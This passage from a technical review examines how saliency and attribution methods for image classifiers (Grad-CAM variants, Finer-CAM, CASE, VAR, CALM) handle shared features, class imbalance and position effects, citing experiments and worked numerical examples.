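| Collar | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Muzzle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.38 |

The map for "dog" ranks the collar first. A deletion test that tracks the dog score gives the same ranking, because removing the collar lowers the score by 3 and removing the muzzle lowers it by 2. But the collar has no effect on the classifier's answer. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the general point that the gradient with respect to an input can be large for the class score and zero for the class probability.

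The collar's value of 3 is also arbitrary. Subtracting $3c$ from both scores leaves every image's probabilities unchanged but removes the collar from both maps. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) extends this to deep networks, where adding the same function to all class scores can change their gradients in any way without changing the training loss. This may explain part of the attribution to the 50/50 watermark in Clark and colleagues' networks, if those networks compute separate scores for dogs and cats.

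With more than two classes, a shared feature can be useful. If the classifier also has a class "car" with a constant score of 0, removing the collar lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.79, because the collar helps rule out a car. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in their wings. Grad-CAM's maps for the two species are almost identical and highlight the body, whose colour raises both scores.

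Whether that map is wrong depends on which question it is meant to answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and note that most existing metrics test only answers to the first. They also distinguish questions about a single class from questions about a group, such as "Why dog?". The same feature, such as a collar or a blue body, can answer one of these questions well and be useless for another.

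### Subtracting the rival's score

The simplest way to answer the second kind of question is to explain the difference between two scores. Finer-CAM does this with Grad-CAM. If $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for the target class $c$, and $\alpha_k^d$ its weight for a similar class $d$, the new weight is

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the method averages over the three most similar classes. These settings dim shared features without removing them. In the two-class example, the collar would keep a value of 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 2 for the muzzle.

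Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps gives a different and noisier result, because Grad-CAM has already set each map's negative values to zero. If a location has a value of −1 for the target and −3 for the rival, both finished maps are 0 there, although the location favours the target by 2.

To test Finer-CAM, Zhang, Gu and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than the rival class's. On images of 525 bird species, this difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The gain is small and depends on the rival class. Finer-CAM scored 0.198 when it compared the target only with the second most likely class, but 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM, when it used only the fourth most likely.

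Wang and Wang (2022) proposed subtracting the maps of all other classes from a class's map, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. For most gradient-based methods, this amounts to explaining the softmax probability instead of the class score. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work with bird photographs for which a network split its probability between species. Ordinary maps for the two most likely species looked much alike, but the weighted maps were almost complementary.

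They also kept only the regions that a map marked as evidence for the second most likely species and blurred the rest. The probability of that species, counting only the top two, was 0.29 on the original images. It rose to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the weighted version. This is better evidence than the look of the maps because it shows that the regions marked by the weighted version can change the network's choice.

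### The CASE test

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests whether an attribution method produces different maps for different classes. For each image, the test takes the top 5% of pixels from the map for the most likely class and the top 5% from the map for the second most likely, then measures the proportion of pixels the two sets share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%.

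They applied the test to their own method, CASE, and to five members of the Grad-CAM family, which weight a network's feature maps in different ways. For each network, they sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept those it classified correctly.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| AblationCAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
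| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM map changed with the class, but their picture contained both a dog and a cat. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and the second most likely class is often similar to the first. As a result, much of the evidence for the two classes is in the same place.

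The good results on DenseNet depended on which layer was used. When Williamson and colleagues switched from its last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and ScoreCAM still passed. Fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) per class were active in the convolutional layer, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. The researchers suggest that a small, selective set of channels makes it easier to separate the classes.

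Accurate maps can fail this test, as in the collar example, where accurate maps of the two scores must both highlight the collar. Passing is weak evidence on its own, because two random maps would share only about 5% of their selected pixels. The test shows whether a method could be used to answer "Why A and not B?", but a method that passes may still give the wrong answer.

CASE itself starts from a table of the network's mistakes and picks the three classes that it most often confuses with the target. It computes the gradient of each class score with respect to the network's last feature maps. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient for the target and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient for the three rivals, CASE removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the direction of $\bar\gamma$:

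$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies the result by the feature maps and discards negative values.

With "cat" as the only rival, the gradients for the collar and muzzle are (3, 2) for "dog" and (3, 0) for "cat". CASE leaves (0, 2), the same as subtraction. But the two procedures would differ if the cat score were only $1.5c$. The collar would then raise the dog score by 1.5 more than the cat score, yet CASE would still remove it completely, because the direction of the cat gradient would be unchanged. If the cat score were $3c + 2w$, with $w$ for whiskers, the collar would raise both scores equally, but CASE would leave it with 0.92. A watermark that is common on dogs, rarer on cats and absent from all other classes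 might raise both animals' scores by different amounts. CASE could then hide this shortcut from a developer looking for it.

Masking the top 5% of pixels on the CASE maps lowered a ResNet's confidence by an average of 0.141, not significantly more than the 0.136 for Grad-CAM. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE. If CASE found the deciding features much more reliably, its masks should have lowered the class probability more. However, the experiment did not measure the rival class's probability, so it may have missed part of CASE's benefit.

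### Birds that differ in known parts

An earlier paper, *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021), came closer to checking whether the difference between two classes' maps falls in the right place. It used a dataset of 200 bird species annotated with 312 attributes, such as crown colour and bill shape, and identified 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three body parts. If two species differ only in head and wing, subtracting one species' map from the other's should leave only the head and the wing.

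Pixels were ranked by the size of the difference at each one, and the ranking was scored by average precision, which is high when pixels in the differing parts rank above all others.

| Method | One differing part | Three differing parts | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10.0 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.8 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM | 24.1 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
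| CALM | 30.4 | 36.3 | 34.3 |

Even the best score is far from 100, so subtraction alone does not isolate the distinctive parts. Some of the shortfall may come from the annotations used for scoring, because the network may not use the annotated differences. It could distinguish a crow from a cormorant by the water in the background, and a map that correctly highlighted the water would then score lower.

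CALM (class activation latent mapping) changes the network itself. At each location $z$ in the image $x$, the network estimates how likely the deciding cue is to be there and which class $y$ it would indicate. The probability of a class is the sum over all locations,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x),$$

and each term of the sum is that location's score on the map. Since the classes compete for probability at every location, adding a constant to all class scores has no effect on the map, whereas it changes a CAM map. The disadvantage is that developers have to train a new network and cannot use CALM to explain one that they already have. Accuracy rose slightly on the birds, from 70.6% to 71.8%, but fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet.

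### Competition between finished maps

Maps can also be compared across classes after training. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3 showed the 3 clearly, whichever digit they were supposed to explain. They kept a pixel's positive score only if no other class gave that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gave it a lower one. With this rule, the maps went almost blank when the network's weights were randomised. This follows largely from the rule itself, since with $k$ classes and random scores, a pixel keeps its score with a probability of only $1/k$.

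Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, replace this strict rule with a softmax across classes at each pixel. Their method is called VAR, for "visualizing actually relevant features". If $H_c(i)$ is the score of pixel $i$ on the map for class $c$, and $K$ is the set of classes under comparison, the class's share of the pixel is

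$$M_c(i) = \frac{e^{H_c(i)/t}}{\sum_{k\in K} e^{H_k(i)/t}}, \qquad t = 0.1.$$

VAR multiplies $H_c(i)$ by this share and sets the pixel to zero unless the share exceeds $1/|K|$ by more than 0.01, so a feature common to all the classes disappears. A feature that only two of four classes share can remain on both of their maps, because each class's share is about half and the threshold is about a quarter. The user can choose the classes or use the most likely ones together with the least likely.

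The main test used grids of four ImageNet photographs, with the four correct classes as $K$. On a ResNet50, VAR raised the share of Grad-CAM's attribution in the correct quarter of the grid from 72% to 91%, and Guided Backpropagation's from 35% to 89%. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM improved only from 40% to 43%. The revised version of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (February 2026), reports gains of up to twofold across 18 attribution methods and seven network designs.

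Finding the right quarter of a grid is easier than separating shared from distinctive features on one object. The evidence on the harder task comes mostly from individual pictures. For one photograph, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass", while VAR highlighted the handle for the mug and the shape of the cup for the glass. In an insertion test that started from a blurred photograph, VAR made little difference on the ResNet50 and lowered several scores on the transformer. Walter and colleagues suggest that this test favours maps that cover the whole object.

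VAR's scores also poorly measure how strongly a feature favours one class. Suppose $K$ contains only the classes "dog" and "cat", and a watermark scores 0.6 on the map for "dog" and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the map for "cat".

| Score for "cat" | Plain difference | VAR score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

A small lead for "dog" restores most of the watermark's original score, and a larger lead adds little. VAR can therefore help detect that a feature favours a class, but two networks that rely on the watermark to very different degrees could get similar maps.

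### Averaging over eyes, rocks and watermarks

Each contrastive map still explains only one image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses Segment Attribution Tables (SATs) to look for patterns across many images. A separate program finds named parts in each image, such as eyes or a watermark. The table lists each part's average attribution per pixel and its rank within the image, and the researchers then average these values over all images. Because the parts have names, a watermark counts as one feature even if its position varies between images.

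For 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked first, followed by other parts of the face. This ranking depends partly on how often the program finds each part, because one version of the average ranks a part last in images where the program doesn't find it. If a watermark ranks first in the 20% of images that contain it and twelfth in the rest, its average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 9.8, so a developer would easily overlook it. Hinns and Martens therefore also report averages over only the images in which the program found the part.

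One experiment on backgrounds used a dataset in which each action has a typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing and water for diving. It compared a network trained on these images with another whose training set also included actions in unusual settings. Across the six combinations of three actions and two networks, the person was the most influential part in only one. In the second network's maps, the person received more attribution for all three actions, and rock, water and sea generally received less. These differences are in the expected direction, but the experiment did not remove the backgrounds to measure how much the networks relied on them.

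In the watermark experiment, Hinns and Martens varied the class frequency gap directly by putting watermarks on a growing share of zebra photographs and on no horse photographs, so the gap equaled the share of zebra photographs with a watermark. They trained one network at each level and computed LRP maps for a test set in which every image had a watermark. The watermark's rank rose clearly once about 15% of the zebra photographs had one, while accuracy on the test images stayed fairly stable until about 25%. Since all networks were tested on the same images, visual salience cannot explain the change in rank.

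Above 25%, the relationship reversed. The watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap between clean and watermarked test images grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At 50 points, the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every image without one as a horse. The rank was therefore good for detecting a weak shortcut but a poor measure of a strong one, partly because no feature can rank above first.

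### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging over 100 images cuts independent random errors to about a tenth, but an error that recurs in every image stays the same size. The 50/50 watermark kept its high score in Clark and colleagues' averages over many images and networks. The maps in the SAT experiments also tended to give the edges of parts the highest scores, so Hinns and Martens widened the outlines by two pixels to include them. Averaging cannot show whether the network depends on those edges.

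Some random error can also remain. For methods with negative scores, SATs average the signed scores within a part and then take the absolute value. Opposite signs within one watermark therefore cancel, which may remove some of the false attribution that suppressors cause, but opposite averages from different images do not cancel. If a watermark's average score is 0.2 on half of the images and −0.2 on the other half, the table shows 0.2, while a signed average would show 0.

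Comparing classes removes a different part of the systematic error. With gradient times input, the difference between two maps at a pixel is

$$x_i\left(\frac{\partial s_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial s_{\text{cat}}}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

A contrastive map assigns zero to a pixel that affects both class scores equally, however bright the pixel is. Otherwise, the attribution still scales with the pixel's value. The map can therefore assign zero to a watermark that favours neither class, yet exaggerate the importance of a bright watermark that slightly favours dogs.

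The published tests of CALM, Finer-CAM, CASE and VAR do not vary the class frequency gap, so they cannot show whether contrastive scores track that gap or the classifier's reliance on a feature. The eBAM team tested contrastive excitation backpropagation only on the contrast between object and scene classifiers. Clark and colleagues' watermark data would allow a finer test. A good contrastive map should give the 50/50 watermark a score near zero and the 80/20 watermark a clearly higher one, with splits such as 65/35 in between if reliance also rises gradually. The test would need to start with classes of equal size, because Williamson and colleagues warn that CASE's choice of rivals may fail when some classes have far more images than others.

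## How imbalanced data distorts the relationship

Benchmarks usually have classes of equal size, but most real photo collections do not. One class may have far more images than another. A feature may also be rare in the whole collection, or every feature may be common while a particular combination, such as a dog without a watermark, is rare.

### The 80/20 watermark with unequal classes

Suppose a collection has 100 dogs and 900 cats. As in the example with equal classes, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry the watermark.

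| | With watermark | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 80 | 20 |
| Cats | 180 | 720 |

The class frequency gap is still 0.6, and the mark is still four times as likely on a dog as on a cat. But marked cats now outnumber marked dogs, so the probability that a marked image shows a dog is only 80/260 ≈ 0.31. For an unmarked image, it is 20/740 ≈ 0.03.

The watermark also carries less information. Before a check for the mark, the uncertainty about the class is $H(0.1) = 0.469$ bits, because "cat" is already a safe guess. The mark carries

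$$0.469 - \big(0.26 \times H(0.31) + 0.74 \times H(0.03)\big) \approx 0.105 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 0.278 bits for equal classes. Most of this fall comes from the lower uncertainty at the start. The mark removes 22% of the uncertainty here and 28% with equal classes.

An ideal classifier that uses only the watermark answers "cat" for every image and is right 90% of the time. Covering all the watermarks would change none of its answers, so an ablation test that measures accuracy would give the watermark an importance of zero, even though covering it lowers the probability of "dog" on marked images from 0.31 to 0.10. A mark with a likelihood ratio of 4 can change the best guess only if dogs make up more than a fifth of the images.

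Real classifiers also use the animal, so the watermark can still decide some cases. With equal classes, it tips the answer to "dog" when the rest of the image favours "cat" by less than 4 to 1. With one dog for every nine cats, it does so only when the rest of the image favours "dog" by between 2.25 to 1 and 9 to 1. The same watermark can therefore affect accuracy by very different amounts in two collections, even if both classifiers give it the same weight as evidence.

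### Which ablation measure to use

A better measure separates the feature's evidence from the class sizes. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) does this with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other. For a feature $X$,

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{dog}\mid X)}{P(\text{cat}\mid X)} = \log_2\frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{cat})} + \log_2\frac{P(X\mid \text{dog})}{P(X\mid \text{cat})}.$$

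The first term on the right depends only on the class sizes and the second only on the feature. The watermark adds $\log_2 4 = 2$ to the log-odds, however many cats there are. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) uses this measure to score each image patch by how much removing it changes the log-odds of a class.

The next table compares the measures for the ideal watermark-only classifier. The ablation covers the watermark's area in every test image with a grey patch that is not evidence for either class.

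| Share of dogs | Information (bits) | P(dog), marked image | P(dog), covered image | Accuracy lost (points) | AUROC lost | Fall in log-odds, marked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.278 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 2 |

AUROC is just as stable as log-odds because it compares random dogs with random cats, regardless of how many there are of each. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, found the same advantage in random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much performance dropped, once by error rate and once by AUROC. With 500 examples and only 1% of them in the smaller class, importance scores based on the error rate no longer separated useful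 features from noise, but those based on AUROC still did. The error rate depended mostly on examples from the larger class, and their predicted class hardly ever changed after the shuffling.

Log-odds also have weaknesses. They treat a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 as about equal to one from 0.5 to 0.91, although only the second is likely to matter to a user. Covering part of an image can itself push a network towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking irrelevant parts of medical images made a classifier answer "healthy" more often, even when the tumour was still visible. A developer can estimate this effect by covering an equally large area without a watermark, then subtract it from the effect of covering the watermark. AUROC is less vulnerable because lowering the log-odds of all images equally doesn't change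 their ranking.

The change in log-odds is therefore the best choice for single images, and the change in AUROC is the best choice for whole test sets. Accuracy measures only how many answers would change in a collection with these class sizes. Janitza and colleagues accept it for that purpose.

### Replacements drawn from an unbalanced collection

Class sizes can also distort ablation, depending on what fills the removed region. In *Brain Biomarker Interpretation in ASD Using Deep Learning and fMRI*, Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018) replaced a region of an image with the same region from other images in the collection. To test this, they generated 900 simple striped images of one class and 100 of another, divided each image into nine patches, and designed one patch to be equally important for both classes. Their small convolutional network classified all the images correctly.

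With replacements drawn at random, the network misclassified only 10% of the altered images from the larger class. This is expected if the network followed the patch, because 90% of the replacements came from the larger class and would not change the prediction. By the same reasoning, the network should have misclassified about 90% of the altered images from the smaller class. The patch would then look nine times as important for the smaller class, even though the network used it in the same way for both.

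Li and colleagues corrected the sampling: they grouped the replacements by their correlation with the original patch and gave each group equal weight, so the many similar replacements no longer dominated the average. The error rates became 49% and 50%.

### Prevalence and the class frequency gap

Unequal class sizes change a feature's prevalence without changing its class frequency gap. In the example, the watermark's prevalence falls from 50% to 26% because most images now show cats. Experiments that vary a feature's frequency can also change both quantities at once, making it unclear which one affected the network.

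This happens in BAM's series over $k$, where Yang and Kim increased the number of images with a dog tenfold while the gap shrank to zero. The last column of the table compares bamboo forests, which always contain a dog, with the average of the other nine classes.

| $k$ | Images with a dog | Prevalence | Class frequency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 40% | 0.67 |
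| 0.7 | 7,000 | 70% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 10,000 | 100% | 0.00 |

The two changes may work against each other, because more examples can make the dog easier to learn, as Lim and colleagues found for features of larger groups. This could partly explain why the networks' reliance on the dog hardly fell up to $k = 0.6$. Clark and colleagues' comparison is cleaner in this respect, because the watermark's prevalence is 50% in both the 80/20 and the 50/50 data.

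Varying only the prevalence while keeping the gap constant is harder, because the information changes as well. With equal classes, a mark on 60% of dogs and no cats has the same gap of 0.6 as the 80/20 mark, but it carries 0.396 bits instead of 0.278 because every image with the mark shows a dog.

A robot localisation study seems to show directly that common features matter less. In *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025) trained a network to recognise places in a simulated office from the kinds of objects nearby. The network takes a graph of labelled objects and places as input, so it is not an image classifier. The office had 110 objects, including 35 computers, 28 chairs, 15 trash cans and 11 couches. Removing all the trash cans or all the couches did the most damage by their score, while removing the computers or chairs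 did little.

However, Bissessur and colleagues divided both the damage and the changes in attribution by each object's frequency, so part of the inverse relationship comes from the calculation. If removing all 35 computers did as much damage as removing all 11 couches, couches would still score about three times as high. The rarest objects also do not fit the pattern well. There were only eight paintings, yet Integrated Gradients ranked them last in all three runs.

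### Few images, accidental shortcuts

A small class can make a useless feature look informative. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that appears in half of the images of each class, independently of everything else. The probability that all $n$ images of the smaller class agree on it, by all having it or all lacking it, is

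$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

A feature found in half of all images has only a 1 in 512 chance of being present in all of a class's ten images or absent from all of them, but photographs contain many possible features. Among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would be uniform in this way. Each would appear in about half of a large second class, so its class frequency gap in the training data would be about 0.5, although its true gap is zero. More images of the larger class can show that the feature is common there too, but they don't add variety to the smaller class.

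A small sample also makes importance rankings unreliable. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of weakening random forests on artificial tabular data. Removing training examples scrambled the order of importance, but removing features left the order of the rest largely intact, even when performance fell just as far. The results on real data were less consistent. A ranking from a classifier trained on a handful of images therefore deserves less trust than one from an equally inaccurate classifier trained on many.

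Networks also represent small classes differently from large ones. In *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-32 on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. They examined the network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of 64 features. These features are internal signals that need not correspond to recognisable image content such as a watermark.

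For each class, they found the feature that contributed most to the score on average. Its contribution averaged 8.3 across the four smallest classes and 2.6 across the six larger ones. With balanced training data, it was between 1.5 and 3.4 in every class. Two features were enough to determine over 90% of the predictions for the four smallest classes. Relying on so few features did not generalise well, since accuracy on the smallest class fell from 96% in training to 62% on new images, while accuracy on the largest class fell only from 98% to 94%.

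These contributions are the same as gradient times input at the last layer. A feature of a small class may therefore have a higher raw score partly because that class's contributions are larger in scale. Dividing each score by the class total would remove the difference in scale, but the small class's scores would still be concentrated on fewer features.

*The Hidden Influence of Latent Feature Magnitude When Learning with Imbalanced Data* (Dablain and Chawla, 2024) found that the internal features used most often within a class also made the largest contributions. This held on three image datasets, with and without synthetic examples added to the small classes, but not on tabular data. It is weak evidence that frequency causes importance, because the study counted how often a feature was used to predict images of a class, and a feature with large contributions will naturally be used more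 often. The study also found that small and large classes needed similar numbers of features to classify a single image, so the contrast in the earlier study may not generalize.

### Rare combinations

With 100 dogs and 900 cats, only 20 of the 1,000 images show a dog without a watermark. A network could learn from these images that dogs don't always have the watermark. But misclassifying all 20 would lower its accuracy by only two percentage points, so ordinary training does little to correct the error.

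Hackstein and Bender tested a similar case with tissue images from different hospitals. One hospital supplied 90% of the smaller class and 10% of the larger, a gap of 0.8. They kept the smaller class at 100 images and made the larger one up to 30 times that size, while balancing the two classes within each training batch. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital, was lowest with classes of equal size, rose with moderate imbalance and fell again at 30 to 1.

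Adding images to the larger class helped at first because the network learned better features from them. But the smaller class still had only ten images from the other hospitals. Unequal class sizes are therefore not always harmful in themselves, and a developer who discards images to equalise the classes may strengthen a shortcut.

In *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for rare combinations of attributes in 12 existing image collections. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label every image with 20 attributes, such as colour, material and shape. Images with a common attribute were usually recognised well, but a single rare attribute did not consistently lower accuracy. For example, a rare colour may appear on an object with an ordinary shape and texture.

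They then ranked the attributes of each type by frequency and added up an image's 20 ranks. Accuracy fell as this total rose. The total measures how many rare attributes an image has, not how often the exact combination occurs. A white dog on grass could get a low total even if no other image combined these three common attributes. The study also measured only accuracy, so it does not show which features the networks use.

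### Attribution maps under class imbalance

Few studies directly test attribution maps under class imbalance. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) studies frost prediction, not images. It averages the explanation of a rare event with those of similar cases, giving closer cases more weight.

Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) tested this directly on images in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*. They used a ResNet-50 that recognises 40 attributes in celebrity portraits, and adapted Grad-CAM to explain whichever answer the network gave, such as "bald" or "not bald". For each attribute, they marked the region where they expected the evidence, such as the forehead for baldness, and measured the share of attribution inside it. They then trained a second network with more weight on the rarer answer, so that one bald person counted as much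 as about 42 people who were not bald.

| Attribute | Portraits with it | Ordinary network, "yes" | Ordinary network, "no" | Weighted network, "yes" | Weighted network, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48% | 0.556 | 0.547 | 0.554 | 0.651 |
| Young | 78% | 0.330 | 0.962 | 0.734 | 0.900 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.710 | 0.001 | 0.770 | 0.571 |
| Bald | 2.3% | 0.744 | 0.001 | 0.687 | 0.431 |

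In the ordinary network, the maps for the common answer were often blank or highlighted the corners of the image. For "young", the common answer is "yes", and "yes" gets the low score, so the effect is not just a difference between presence and absence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network gives the common answer by default, using a constant in its last layer, and needs evidence from the image only for the rare one.

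This explanation is consistent with the class imbalance, but a blank map can still mislead. The ordinary network missed only 1.8% of people with glasses and wrongly found glasses on 0.2% of people without them. Its answer must therefore depend on whether glasses are present, so their absence is part of the reason for "no glasses". A developer who looked only at maps for this more common answer would not learn this. The attribution method matters too, since two variants of Grad-CAM raised the score for "not bald" from 0.001 to 0.141 and 0.158.

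Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found the opposite pattern, with the maps of small classes changing most. They trained one network on CIFAR-100, a balanced dataset of 100 classes, and another on a version with very unequal class sizes, then compared the two networks' class activation maps for the same images. The maps were very similar for large classes but much less so for small ones. In one example from a small class, the map for a speedboat highlighted the ocean around it.

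Wan and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of shortcuts, because the few images of a small class often share a background. They acknowledge that the balanced network's maps may be wrong and that confusion between classes or chance in training could also make maps differ. A small but balanced training set would have helped separate the effect of having few images from that of unequal classes. For images from small classes, the map for the most likely large class resembled the balanced network's map more closely than the map for the correct class did. This could mean that large classes have better maps, as Wan and colleagues believe, or simply that these maps cover the object in the middle of the picture.

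Both results can be right. The portrait collection is so large that even bald people appear in thousands of pictures, and a yes-or-no question has an obvious default answer. With 100 classes, no single answer is nearly as safe, and the smallest classes may have fewer than 20 images to learn the object from. Neither study measured reliance by removing the highlighted regions, so we cannot tell from the changes in the maps how much of the difference comes from the networks and how much from the attribution methods.

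## How position distorts the relationship

Class frequency measures how many images contain a feature, but not where it appears in them. Suppose half of the dogs and half of the cats carry the same watermark, always at the top on dogs and at the bottom on cats. The class frequency gap is 0, yet the mark's position identifies the class of every marked image. Since half of the images are marked, the mark and its position together provide 0.5 bits of information about the class, compared with 0.278 bits for the 80/20 watermark.

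A feature's map score can change with its position for two reasons. The classifier may rely on the feature more in one place than in another, in which case a good map should show different scores. Or the classifier may rely on it equally everywhere while the map scores it differently. A developer can check which is happening by pasting the same watermark into several places in the same test images. If removing the watermark changes the classifier's output by the same amount everywhere but its map score varies, the map is inaccurate.

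### Objects at the centre and at the edge

Zhang and colleagues, who set network weights by hand for *AttributionLab*, also trained a network on one image per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either object in an image was enough to identify its class.

The trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on images with only the edge object or only the centre object. Its accuracy was 100% on the edge objects and 50% on the centre objects. With only two test images, 50% means the network gave the same answer for both centre objects.

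This proves that a network can fail to use a perfectly informative feature, but it is weak evidence that networks rely more on features at the edge. The edge objects were in opposite corners, so they differed in position as well as shape. A network that detected only the position of the small object would also have scored 100%. Putting both edge objects in the same corner would have shown whether their shape mattered.

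### How padding reveals location

Convolutional networks can use position in this way, even though each filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the picture, computes the same weighted sum everywhere. Many networks then keep only the average or maximum of each feature map, which should discard the location. But in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with a single 5-by-5 filter and a global maximum to tell whether a patch was at the top left or bottom right. The network did this perfectly, although the patch was identical in both places.

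The network can do this because of what happens at the border. A filter centred on an outermost pixel extends beyond the picture, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called zero padding. Take a row of five pixels and a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour:

$$y_t = x_{t+1}, \qquad t = 1,\dots,5, \qquad x_6 = 0.$$

If the only bright pixel is at the right end ($x_5 = 1$), then $y_4 = 1$ and the maximum is 1. If it is at the left end ($x_1 = 1$), its copy would go to $y_0$, which doesn't exist, so the maximum is 0. With two such layers, a bright pixel second from the left also disappears.

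In deep networks, this effect extends far from the picture's edge. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs at the top left or bottom right of a black image and widened the black border around them. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard 224-by-224 picture, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge.

They also tested whether networks use location when the task doesn't require it. Each image had a red block and a green block side by side, and the class depended on which block was on the left. In training, the blocks were near the top in one class and near the bottom in the other. The table shows accuracy on new images with the same vertical positions as in training and with those positions swapped between the classes, averaged over ten networks for each type of border.

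| Border | Same positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding, which joins opposite edges | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so that every filter weight reaches every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the networks followed the position of the blocks on over 90% of the swapped images. The order of the colours was equally informative, but the networks hardly used it. As the last row shows, a network could learn the order when it could not use position, though less accurately. Every image in both classes contained a red block and a green block, so counting objects would not have revealed this shortcut.

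Networks trained on ordinary photographs also encode location. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two ImageNet classifiers and trained a single convolutional layer to predict each point's horizontal position from their feature maps. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the layer took the photograph itself as input. The two classifiers' correlations were just as high on a black picture, so the position information did not come from the photographs' content.

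When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell to 0.38. Part of this fall may have come from disrupting a network trained with padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues later concluded in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) that networks without padding cannot encode position at all. This is compatible with the first row of the table because the two experiments measure different things. Without padding, a network has no zeros at the border to mark locations in an empty picture, but it can still lose its response to an object near the border because some filter weights never reach the outer pixels.

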